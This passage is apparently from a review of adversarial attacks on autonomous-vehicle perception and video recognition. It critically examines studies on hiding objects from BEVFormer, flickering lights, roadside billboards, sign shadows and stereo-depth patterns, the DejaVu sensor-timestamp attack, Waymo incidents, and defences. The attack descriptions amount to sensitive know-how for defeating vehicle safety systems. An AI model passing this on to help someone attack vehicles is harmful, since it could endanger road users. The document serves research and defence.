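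They say that errors accumulate in BEVFormer's memory, but their measurements suggest that the accumulation soon stops. Under a continuous attack, the difference between the altered and clean features was 0.11 at the first frame and 0.27 at the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When ten clean frames came before a single altered one, the difference was 0.16. The experiment ended at that altered frame, so it does not show how quickly clean input would repair the memory.

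The comparison also cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of other design choices. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) attributes BEVFormer's weakness to the stages after feature extraction, because a map of the whole surrounding space contains many redundant features that an attacker can corrupt. BEVFormer may therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to its use of earlier frames.

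In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the history while keeping the current image fixed. They inserted a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 metres ahead of the vehicle, and optimized its colours to hide it from BEVFormer. They backpropagated through every memory update, so the optimization accounted for how the cone would look in earlier frames. The cone stayed in one place in the scene while the recorded vehicle approached it, and the model processed 17 to 22 earlier frames before the current one. The score is the model's highest confidence in a cone within one metre of the correct position.

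| Cone in the current image | Cone in the earlier images | Average score | Cones scoring below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.793 | 0 of 181 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0.239 | 129 of 181 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.103 | 155 of 181 |

Changing the history from clean to adversarial more than halved the remaining score, which is direct evidence that altered past frames influence the current output. However, altering the current frame alone had already lowered the score by 0.554, or 80% of the total drop of 0.690. The split might have been different if the history had been altered first, because the two effects may overlap.

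The middle row is the more worrying for a defender. Although the memory contained earlier views of an ordinary cone, one altered image still hid the cone in 71% of cases. Clean history helped, but far less than a conventional tracker's two-second reserved age would help against a single missed detection. A tracker placed after BEVFormer could still maintain the cone's track through one such frame.

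Random colourings that changed the image about as much left an average score of 0.823, so ordinary variation in the cone's appearance does not explain the result. The test was narrow, though. Cui and colleagues started with 450 placements and kept only the 181 in which all three of their detectors recognized the clean cone. They altered only the front camera's images and had full access to the model. In a separate test at several distances, a cone trained for several angles scored 0.068 at 6.5 metres but 0.596 at 10 metres, so the model might still detect it before the vehicle got close.

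The results were different for LiDAR history. BEVFusion, which combines camera images with LiDAR, reads the current sweep and nine earlier ones. For this model, Cui and colleagues also changed the cone's shape by up to 10 centimetres and built the LiDAR history in three ways.

| Cone in the LiDAR history | Clean score | Adversarial score | Adversarial scores below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, present only in the current sweep | 0.327 | 0.191 | 78% |
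| Current points copied into earlier sweeps | 0.395 | 0.246 | 59% |
| Points simulated separately for each sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 82% |

The realistic history, with points simulated for each sweep, gave almost the same adversarial score as no history at all. The difference was 0.011, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The realistic history did raise the clean score, because a normal cone is easier to detect when it appears in ten sweeps. The attack therefore looks almost twice as strong with a realistic history, with a drop of 0.263 instead of 0.136, even though the scores after the attack are about the same. The 78% in the first row is also misleading, since many of those cones probably scored below 0.3 before the attack.

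None of these LiDAR tests combined an adversarial current sweep with a history of clean cones, so they do not measure how much clean LiDAR memory would help. They also assumed correct timing, but an attacker might shift the sensors' timestamps so that the system combines data from different moments.

The camera experiment does not test the opposite case, an adversarial history with a clean current image, so it does not show whether an attacker could alter a few past frames, stop, and still hide an object from BEVFormer. A useful test would alter one, two or four earlier frames and track the score through the clean frames that follow. A tracker would probably keep the object if the score recovered within a few frames, but would drop it if the score stayed low for longer than the tracker's reserved age.

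## Physical tests, hardware tests and the record from deployed vehicles

Choosing individual frames, as tracker hijacking and AdvMTO do, is easy in a recording but hard on a road, where an altered object stays in view until the vehicle passes it. A car approaching a roadside board at 20 mph (32 km/h) covers the last 100 feet in 3.4 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 100 images of the board. Between 100 feet and 10 feet, the board's width in the image grows tenfold and the viewing angle changes.

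A board that worked in only a single frame would probably achieve little. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, point out that a vehicle may quickly correct a steering error on the next frame, and that it may process only every few frames and take a majority vote. Targeting a particular frame is also usually impractical without knowing the timing of the camera and the model. Physical studies therefore replace frame selection with changes that last for the whole approach, such as a printed board, or that vary over time without having to match particular frames, such as a flickering lamp.

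### Flickering light

Pony, Naeh and Mannor, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), attacked action-recognition models by changing the colour of the light. Their perturbation adds a single colour to each whole frame, so a lamp can produce it. It has three values per frame, or 270 for the 90-frame clips that their version of I3D takes as input.

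They avoided temporal sparsity because a change in the brightness of a whole frame looks like a flash if the neighbouring frames stay the same. Instead, they penalized sudden jumps and let the colour drift across all 90 frames. Viewers overlooked single altered frames in the test by Hwang and colleagues, but those frames contained fine patterns of small changes, which a lamp cannot produce.

Most of the results come from digital tests on Kinetics-400 with full access to the model. The table shows how the attack on I3D changes as the attacker knows less about the clip. The last column gives the mean pixel change as a share of the full pixel range.

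| What the attacker knows | Fooling rate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| The clip and its first frame | 100% | 1.0% |
| Only which frame comes first | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Neither | 83.1% | 18.0% |

Only the last row describes an attacker who can't synchronize with the camera. Its mean change of 18% is about 46 units out of 255. Flicker that strong causes many errors even without optimization. When Pony and colleagues limited the largest change to 20% of the range, their universal perturbation fooled I3D 93% of the time, and random flicker between the same extremes fooled it 48% of the time. With a limit of 5%, the rates were 26% and 12%. A flicker faint enough to pass for ordinary lighting would therefore fail on most clips, unless the attacker had computed it for that clip.

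In the physical test, a person performed actions on camera in a room lit by a colour-changing LED bulb. In one example, I3D correctly recognized ironing until the flicker began, then labelled it as drawing. The label changed only after a delay, and recovered after a similar delay when the flicker stopped, because the model's 90-frame window had to fill with new frames. At 30 frames a second, the window holds three seconds of video, so altered frames can affect the output for up to three seconds after the light returns to normal.

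The room test shows that the effect can occur with a real lamp and camera, but Pony and colleagues give examples without a success rate. They also acknowledge that people can see the universal version. The bulb supplied much of the light in the room, and a lamp would change the light far less on a street in daylight.

Pulsed light can also interfere with how a camera forms each image. Many cameras quickly take several exposures of different lengths and merge them, assuming the lighting stays the same. Domeke, Kühr and Gilliatt (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used light pulses to make the exposures inconsistent. On a consumer Wyze camera, this triggered the low-visibility response in all 10 trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes never did. The attack does not need exact synchronization with the camera, which removes one obstacle to using light. But the attacker still can't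 choose individual frames, and the trials measured the camera's response, not the output of a driving model.

### Printed and moving billboards

Zhou and colleagues tested a printed billboard on a real road, but without an autonomous vehicle. A person drove past the board on a university campus at 20 mph with a dashboard camera running. The researchers then fed the footage to an Nvidia-designed steering network that processes one image at a time, and compared its steering angles with those for the same scene without the perturbation.

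They computed one image for the board from earlier videos of the approach, adding up the steering error over all the frames so that the image would work from many distances and angles. They made one board to steer the car left and another to steer it right, and tried both in three kinds of light. An error counted as dangerous if it exceeded 19.8 degrees, which by their formula would move the car one metre sideways in a third of a second.

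| Light | Intended direction | Mean error predicted from earlier videos | Mean error measured | Frames with a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the measured error as only slightly below the prediction in many cases, but on average it was about half the predicted value. It fell short even though the researchers had filmed the approach in advance and allowed for printing and lighting, which is a reason for caution about digital results in general. The error was dangerous in 268 of 900 frames. If the six drives produced similar numbers of frames, more than half of those 268 came from one drive, at dusk with the board meant to steer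 the car left.

The one-metre figure is probably too high as well. The formula treats the steering error as an immediate change in the car's direction of travel, but a real car turns gradually. The recorded car also did not respond to the network's steering, so the experiment could not show whether the errors would build up or the network would recover as the view changed.

The board stays in view throughout the approach, but it has more effect when it is close because it fills more of the image. In a digital test on an 80-frame scene, a perturbation computed from the last 40 frames caused larger steering errors than one computed from the first 40. An attacker with a fixed board has the most influence in roughly the last second of the approach and cannot choose a different moment.

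A billboard that shows video gives an attacker back some control over timing. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical billboard that uses its own camera to estimate an oncoming car's position and changes its image accordingly. Because the image depends only on that position, the attacker doesn't need to synchronize it with the frames the car's camera records, but does need access to the car's steering network.

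The idea was tested only in the CARLA simulator, on a network that computes steering and speed from the current image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the first scenario, a sequence of images made a car that was driving straight swerve onto the wrong side of the road. With the same images in heavy rain and traffic, it hit another car and a two-wheeler. A single still image did not work in this scenario. In the second scenario, one still image made a car go straight instead of turning right.

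These simulations capture how each steering error changes the car's next view, which the campus recordings could not. The car followed the attacker's path in the scenarios shown, but Patel and colleagues do not give a success rate over repeated trials. Both billboard studies used networks without memory. The studies show that a lasting change can keep producing errors, but not that an error persists once the board is out of view.

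### Shadows on traffic signs

A shadow on a sign can also last for a vehicle's whole approach, and it looks more natural than a printed pattern. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues drew digital shadows on recorded images of German traffic signs. Each sequence has 30 frames of one sign, taken as a vehicle approaches. The shadow keeps the same shape and darkness throughout but changes in size.

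A convolutional network classified each frame separately and recognized 97.3% of the clean test images. The attack used the network's outputs but not its weights. An attack counted as successful if the network misclassified at least a set number of the 30 frames.

| Frames that must be wrong | Triangular shadow | Four-sided shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
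| 29 of 30 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

This measure is more informative than a per-frame fooling rate, because it shows how often the error lasts for most of the approach. It doesn't show which label a vehicle would assign after combining the frames. Any wrong label counts as an error, so if the 17 wrong frames were split among several labels, the correct label could win a vote with 13. The study also has no comparison with randomly placed shadows of similar size and darkness.

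The digital shadows also don't match what a camera would record while approaching a sign with a fixed shadow. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cropped every frame to the edges of the sign and resized it, so the sign fills the same area in all 30 images. A real, stationary shadow would also fill a constant share of the cropped image, but the digital shadow grows, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size. They did not test real shadows, so the results are evidence about how a classifier responds to digital changes and only indirect evidence about a sign on a road.

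### Half a second of false depth

A physical change may not have to last for the whole approach if the vehicle reacts quickly. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used repeating patterns to mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points in two images taken side by side. A repeating pattern can produce several plausible matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. On one commercial camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were.

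In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The attack also worked in CARLA simulations at speeds of up to 40 km/h. These results are stronger evidence of an effect on driving than the recorded billboard footage, because the framework acted on the false input. However, at 30 frames a second, the attack would cover 15 consecutive frames. Unnecessary braking may also be easier to cause than a missed obstacle, since a system has to brake quickly when something seems to be close.

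### Delaying frames without altering them

An attacker with access to a vehicle's internal network can mislead its perception without changing a single pixel. Driving systems that combine sensors have to decide which camera image belongs with which LiDAR sweep. They usually compare timestamps, pairing image i, stamped tᵢ, with the sweep j whose timestamp sⱼ is closest, as long as

|tᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ τ,

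where τ is a tolerance such as 0.1 seconds. The check uses the reported times and ignores the content of the frames. If an attacker makes an old sweep appear current, the system pairs it with a new image even though the two show different moments.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call this attack DejaVu. They first tested it on KITTI, a set of recordings from Karlsruhe. Without the attack, the detector MVXNet scored 84.1 out of 100 for cars. The score is mean average precision, which reflects both how many real objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. When the LiDAR data was one frame late, the score fell to 9.7, a drop of 88.5%. Delaying the camera data had almost no effect.

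Every LiDAR sweep in the test was delayed by one frame, so the result is not comparable with that of an attack on a single frame. MVXNet processes each pair of camera and LiDAR frames separately, so one late sweep would degrade only one set of detections, and a tracker could probably compensate for that.

The drop in score can come from misplaced boxes as well as missed objects. KITTI's LiDAR records ten sweeps a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres between sweeps, so using the previous sweep makes a parked car ahead appear 1.4 metres farther away than it is. For a car four metres long, this shift reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to 0.48. KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 0.7, so a detector could find every car and still score close to zero. Braking 1.4 metres too late can cause a crash, but that is a different failure from not detecting the car. In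 the paper's example, after a five-frame delay, some boxes are shifted towards old positions and some objects are missed.

Tests of BEVFusion on nuScenes are further evidence that old data is much of the problem. The model's score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the LiDAR was one frame late, but by only 7.4% when the camera was one frame late. When both were one frame late, the score was 9.6. Data from the two sensors was then equally late, so the loss must have come from boxes in outdated positions, not from a mismatch between the sensors. nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, so if one frame in this test meant one labelled frame, the delay was half a second, five times as long as on KITTI.

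Tracking depended more on the camera. Shahriar and colleagues used KITTI to test MMF-JDT, which detects and tracks objects together. A three-frame camera delay lowered its tracking accuracy for cars by 73%, on a measure that penalizes missed objects, false objects and swapped identities.

Delaying both sensors by five frames reduced tracking performance by only 1.4%, whereas random delays of up to five frames in both reduced it by 60.5%. A steady delay preserves the frame order that the tracker uses to link objects over time, which random delays scramble. The 1.4% drop is surprisingly small compared with BEVFusion's collapse when both sensors were late. The tracking test may have allowed for the delay when comparing tracks with true positions, in which case it would not measure the harm of acting on old data.

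### What the testbed and the simulation establish

To test whether an attacker could cause such delays on vehicle hardware, Shahriar and colleagues built a network testbed of four Raspberry Pi computers connected through an automotive Ethernet switch. Two replayed KITTI's camera and LiDAR data at about ten frames a second, a third paired the frames, and the fourth belonged to the attacker. The attacker interfered with the computers' shared clock, which made the pairing software accept frames from different moments. The timing errors stayed within the 0.1-second tolerance during five seconds of normal operation and rose sharply above it during the five seconds of attack.

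The testbed result shows that standard pairing software on a realistic network can fail in the way the attack requires, but not how a car would then behave. The accuracy figures come from separate tests with fixed or random delays, and the testbed's irregular timing errors may not have the same effect. The attack also repeatedly interrupted the sensor streams, which a vehicle that monitors its sensors might detect.

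The researchers tested the effect on driving by running Autoware, an open-source driving system that some companies and public programmes use, in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker posed as the car's three LiDAR sensors and repeatedly sent old sweeps with new timestamps. In one case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old data also disrupted the car's estimate of its position, and it ran into a kerb.

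The simulation connects delayed frames to planning, control and collisions, which few of the attacks on recorded clips do. But it presents individual cases and doesn't measure how often they occur. The simulated car also relied mainly on LiDAR to detect objects and used its camera for traffic lights, so it had no camera-based detector to check the old LiDAR sweeps against. The simulation therefore doesn't test the combined camera and LiDAR models that produced the accuracy figures. The simulation and the testbed also used different forms of attack, so neither confirms the complete chain from a disturbed clock to a crash.

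All forms of DejaVu require access to the in-vehicle network, which Shahriar and colleagues say an attacker could gain through a physical connection, a remote break-in through the entertainment or update system, or tampering during manufacture. The attacker must then influence the shared clock, control a sensor's computer, or join the software network through which the driving programs exchange data. In the version tested, this software network does not verify senders by default. The attacker must also know the sensors and the network in detail. An intruder with this much access might have simpler ways to cause harm, although genuine sensor data with false timing would be harder to recognize as an attack. The researchers did not test DejaVu on a physical vehicle, where sensor noise and irregular network delays could make its timing less precise.

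### Reports from deployed vehicles

A brief search of news reports up to December 2026 found no confirmed attack of this kind on a deployed vehicle. The search did not cover official incident databases or recall notices. The failures it did find involved Waymo robotaxis. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

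In November, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars again entered work zones, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the United States, a restriction that Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) describes as temporary. AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, counts eight construction-zone incidents between October 1 and November 6.

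Nothing in this coverage points to tampering. Repeated failures in the same kind of situation suggest a weakness in the software, and Waymo responded with an update meant to keep its vehicles out of closed lanes. AiSeek also mentions a recall of 4,488 vehicles for stopping after a hand gesture, but does not mention any deliberate misuse. If a passer-by can stop a robotaxi by waving, someone who only wants to disrupt traffic has little reason to compute an adversarial perturbation.

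The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence about whether any have happened. Suppose there had been ten, each with an independent chance d of being recognized and made public. The probability of no public reports is (1 − d)¹⁰. If d is 50%, this is about 0.1%, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence against ten attacks. If d is 1%, the probability is about 90%, so a lack of reports would be almost as likely after ten attacks as after none.

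The value of d is probably low. A vehicle that stores only its detections and decisions would keep no copy of an altered frame. A lamp leaves no trace on the road, and in a DejaVu attack even the saved images and sweeps would be genuine. Investigators would see a missed object or sudden braking, which also occur without an attacker, and if nobody was hurt, there might not be an investigation.

The lack of reported attacks is also what we would expect if attacks were too difficult, if nobody had a motive, or if trackers and other sensors corrected the errors, so it does not show that attacks are happening unnoticed. If attacks fail because the system corrects the errors, the vehicles have some protection, but if nobody has tried, the record does not show how they would cope. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the raw frames and independent timing records from around each unexplained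 failure. They could then rerun the perception model and check whether small changes to the input had caused the error.

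## Tests of defences

When an attacker alters only a few frames, some defences compare them with the clean frames on either side. Other defences change the input before the model processes it or train the model to withstand small changes. Researchers often test a defence with fixed attacks, which are not designed to evade it. Such tests can overstate the protection, because an attacker who learns of the defence can use an adaptive attack, which searches for a perturbation that both fools the model and gets past the defence.

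### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, check whether a model gives similar outputs for a frame and for a prediction of that frame. Their detector works as follows:

1. Estimate the optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel, from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow and move the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. The result, called a pseudo-frame, should look like the current frame.
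3. Run the model on both.
4. Flag the current frame if the outputs differ by more than a threshold.

The detector can repeat this with several earlier frames and combine the results. For action recognition, it runs a recurrent classifier on the original clip and on a clip of pseudo-frames and compares the class scores at every frame. Any error that the hidden state carries into later frames therefore adds to the evidence.

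For object detection, the measure matches each box in the pseudo-frame to the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, then averages these overlaps. This should work well when an attack removes or moves many boxes. But the measure ignores class labels, so it would miss an attack that makes the model label a stop sign as a speed limit sign without moving the box. It would also miss invented objects, because extra boxes in the current frame cannot lower the average. Moving one box, as in tracker hijacking, has only a small effect. With ten boxes in view, an overlap of 0.5 for one of them lowers the average from 1 to 0.95.

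Xiao and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the detector rates a random altered frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. For object detection with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, the area was 98.3% with one earlier frame and 99.9% with five. With a budget of 32, it fell to 83.5% and 95.2%. For segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel, it was 100% at every strength.

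They also tested an adaptive attack. If g is the model, Y the attacker's target output and P(i, E) the pseudo-frame made from frame t − i, the attacker looks for the perturbation E that solves

minimize ℓ(g(Xₜ + E), Y) + Σᵢ ℓ(g(P(i, E)), Y).

Because the detector adds random noise to the flow, the attacker averages the second term over 30 draws of that noise. Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. This makes sense for an attack on one frame, because the pseudo-frame takes its pixels from a clean earlier frame and the attacker can influence only where those pixels move.

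An attacker could also alter frame t − 1 with a perturbation that still works after the pixels move, a case the formula does not cover. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) describes an attack whose altered frames closely follow the motion of the original video, but it measures how consistent the video looks, not whether a detector would flag it. The first frame of a clip is another gap because no earlier frame exists to predict it from, and early frames matter most in many recurrent networks. A defender with a stored clip could predict the first frame backwards from the second. Later tests by other researchers found that AdvIT did not perform well under many kinds of attack.

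The detector takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so with a camera recording 30 frames a second, it may keep up or fall as many as 12 frames behind.

Detectors that judge frames one by one need a rule for classifying the whole clip. *PAT* (2021) describes a network that labels individual frames as clean or adversarial, and calls a video adversarial only if it flags at least three frames. On a mixture of sparse and dense attacks, the area under the ROC curve was 94.2%. The threshold of three allows for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, each independently, it would flag at least one frame in 33% of clean 40-frame clips, but three or more in only 0.7%. However, an attacker who alters only one or two frames stays below the threshold even if the detector flags every altered frame.

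### Pooling frames in a statistical test

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whether a batch of inputs as a whole differs from a reference set of clean inputs. Their method computes two statistics from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

The first statistic compares how spread out the features are in a reference set X and a batch Y. The spread V(Z) of a set Z is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs, where identical features have a similarity of 1. The statistic is (V(X) − V(Y))². The second statistic compares how stable the features are. The method adds random noise to each input 200 times and records how the features vary together. Altered inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes have larger effects.

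The method combines the two statistics into one number. It then pools the inputs from X and Y, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recomputes the number for each split. It flags the batch if the original number exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. This limits false alarms to 5%, provided that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set.

In the video trial, Zhou and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' sparse attack on 65 UCF101 videos from two classes, "applying eye make-up" and "archery". They treated each 40-frame clip as a batch and compared it with clean frames from the same class. The test detected 53 of the 65 attacked videos (81.5%) and raised no false alarms on clean ones. They do not report how many frames the attack altered. The setup helps the detector, because a deployed system would not know a video's class in advance and so could not choose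 a matching reference set.

An experiment on still images used batches of 50 small photographs, most of them clean, and an attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Altered images among 50 | Share of batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 65.0% |

When one image in a batch was altered, the test flagged no more batches than its false-alarm limit allows. One altered frame in a 40-frame clip makes up a similar share of the batch (2.5%), so the test would probably miss it too.

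A larger batch makes an attack on a single frame harder to detect. Let n be the size of the reference set, m the size of the batch and η the share of the batch that is altered. According to Zhou and colleagues, reliable detection requires η² · nm/(n + m) to exceed a threshold that depends on how strongly the attack changes the features. When the attacker alters one frame, η = 1/m and the expression becomes n/(m(n + m)), which shrinks as the batch grows. With n = 100, it is about five times as large for a batch of 10 frames as for a batch of 40. A defender who expects one-frame attacks should therefore pool as few frames as possible.

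A recurrent layer in the model could raise the share of altered features, because one altered frame may disturb the features at many later frames. This would affect the detector only if it reads features after that layer, since only one entry changes before it. The video trial does not separate these two cases.

The adaptive tests, all on still images, show that testing a defence only against a fixed attack can overstate how well it works. The spread statistic alone caught every batch of ten images altered by an ordinary attack, but only 18.6% when the attacker also tried to keep the spread normal. The combined test's detection rate fell from 100% to 81.8%, but recovered to 99.8% with batches of 20. A different adaptive attack reduced the combined test's detection rate to 44.8% even with batches of 50, and a recent detector that judges images individually caught none. Every image in these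 batches was altered, so the tests provide little evidence about an adaptive attack on one frame of a clip.

USAD leaves the classifier unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy, but it takes time. A test on 50 images took 0.13 seconds for small photographs and 0.77 seconds for larger ones, and filling a 40-frame window takes 1.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Natural changes in the input can also cause false alarms. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, USAD's two statistics gave false alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches instead of 5%, and a car entering a tunnel would face a much larger change than the difference between these sets of photographs.

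### Changing the input

Some defences try to disrupt an attack without first detecting it. Shuffling the frames at random before they enter the model removes the assumption that the attacker knows which position each frame will have. This matters most for networks with fixed weak positions. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, eight of I3D's 32 positions were weak, so a single altered frame would land on one of them a quarter of the time after a random shuffle. But if the attacker alters four frames, the chance that at least one lands on a weak position is

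1 − C(24, 4) / C(32, 4) = 70%.

An attacker who knows about the shuffling can also optimize the perturbation over many random orders. Shuffling does not protect a model that averages its frames, because their order does not affect the average. Later tests found that shuffling, too, did not perform well under many kinds of attack.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Bertasius and colleagues trained models without attention across time, and their results suggest that the loss would be small on Kinetics-400 but large on Something-Something-V2. A driving model could hardly estimate speed and direction without the order of the frames.

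Random frame sampling prevents the attacker from knowing which frames the model will read. But the model can miss real events as easily as altered frames. If it draws 8 frames from 300, it has a 43% chance of missing a pedestrian who is visible for 30 frames, the same as its chance of missing 30 altered frames. An attacker who knows about the sampling can respond by altering more frames. Some schemes repeat the sampling and take a vote, which makes it possible to prove a limit on what the attacker can do.

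Restoration networks are meant to weaken a perturbation before it reaches later layers. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes OUDefend, which cleans up a video model's internal features along two routes. One shrinks the features and then expands them, which captures the overall scene but loses detail, while the other expands them first to preserve local detail. The developers train OUDefend together with the video model and report that it improves robustness to additive, multiplicative and physically realizable attacks.

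OUDefend did much worse in a later test. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, a model with OUDefend was 51.7% accurate on clean UCF101 clips but only 15.2% accurate under a white-box iterative gradient attack. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack was 19.2%. OUDefend also raised the computation per clip from 1.8 to 19.9 billion operations. According to the paper, earlier tests of OUDefend had covered only black-box attacks, which could explain much of the difference.

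Optical flow can help to repair a video as well as to detect an attack. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) describes a defence for action-recognition models that use flow. Moving one frame's pixels along the estimated flow should reproduce the neighbouring frame, but an attack distorts the flow, so the result no longer matches. The defence adjusts the input until the match improves. It needs no adversarial training, but optimizing each input takes time that a live system may not have. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that leaves the match intact.

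When only a few frames are altered, a simpler defence is to rebuild them from clean neighbouring frames. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes an earlier method that does this for suspicious frames, but notes that its developers tested it only against black-box attacks. The method has to find the altered frames first, so it cannot repair any that its detector misses.

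### Training on attacked clips

Adversarial training makes the model itself less sensitive to perturbations. For each batch of clips, the training procedure first searches for perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered clips:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f(X + E; θ), y), subject to ‖E‖∞ ≤ ε.

The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. With ten attack steps, each update takes 11 forward and backward passes over the whole clip instead of one, so a 32-frame clip requires processing 352 frames per update instead of 32. In a convolutional network, computation grows roughly in proportion to clip length. Where attention compares every frame with every other, doubling the number of frames quadruples the computation for those comparisons. Memory use also grows with clip length, because the backward pass needs stored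 results from all the frames.

Using a single attack step would reduce the 11 passes to two. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) develops a faster form of adversarial training for video. With single-step training, the model may learn to resist the one-step attack but remain weak against attacks with more steps.

Training against changes to every frame also covers attacks on selected frames with the same budget. A perturbation that changes one frame by at most 8 is among those that change all 32 frames by at most 8. Accuracy under the worst attack on every frame is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under an attack on a few. This bound is no longer guaranteed if the attacker makes larger changes to fewer frames. The universal perturbations of Hwang and colleagues, for example, needed budgets of 32 to 64.

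The 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models tests adversarial training against a more specialized attack. It uses four sub-networks, called experts, and a router, a small network that picks one expert for each clip. The joint attack pushes the router towards the expert that the router scored lowest for the clean clip, and also raises the whole model's error. Another term in the loss favours large changes in output for small changes in input. The attack alters every frame but adapts the step size from frame to frame.

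In each pass through the training data, the matching defence first trains the router to make stable choices under attack, then the experts that the router picks when misled, and finally the whole model. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 with ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training method | Clean | Iterative gradient attack | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
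| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| OUDefend | 51.7% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Adaptive adversarial training | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Staged training | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Staged training was clearly the best of the four, and it did not slow the model down in use. It also had the highest clean accuracy, at 54%, though the model was still wrong on nearly half of the clean clips. The comparison includes no model trained without a defence, so it does not show how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

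All the attacks were white-box, but staged training uses attacks from the same family as the joint attack, while the rival defences were not trained on it. The gap of 28 points or more in the last column therefore partly reflects this difference in training. Staged training's leads of 13 points under the iterative attack and 12 under AutoAttack are better evidence of general robustness.

Two results also suggest that the attacks did not find the worst perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training scored higher under AutoAttack than under the simpler iterative attack. With staged training, accuracy under an attack on the router rose from 51.9% to 52.4% when the budget increased from 8/255 to 10/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 10/255, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot rise as the budget grows. The true figure for staged training may be lower than 34%, and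 a new attack designed against it would be a useful check.

### Agreement between cameras, sensors and frames

A vehicle can compare views from several cameras as well as successive frames. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a camera covering 50 degrees with a longer-range one covering 25 degrees. Their test set contained 100 one-second sequences showing signs or traffic lights. The defence has four parts:

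1. Reduce each colour value to 5 bits and smooth the image with a small median filter.
2. Divide the detector's class scores by 3 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the predictions less confident.
3. For each frame, use the camera whose predictions are more certain.
4. Take a weighted vote on each object's label over five to seven frames.

The defence raised the detector's mean average precision from 70.2 to 79.8 out of 100. Much of the evidence concerns natural disturbances. The gain was 16.3 points for rain combined with fog and 11.8 for sun glare on highways, while voting added 2.7 points when rain or glare was intermittent. These gains are useful, but they don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

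The evidence on attacks is less clear. Joshi and colleagues report the same drop in failure rate, from 37.4% to 18.2%, both overall and for a standard gradient attack. However, they attribute all of the remaining 18.2% to causes such as rain, glare, blocked views, small signs and the delay from voting. Their measure also counts missed objects and misplaced boxes as successful attacks, even if the detector would have made the same mistakes without an attack.

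They did test attackers who knew about the defence:

| Attack | Failure rate without defence | Failure rate with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Gradient attack adapted to the defence | 42.1% | 26.4% |
| Universal perturbation adapted to the vote | 39.8% | 23.7% |

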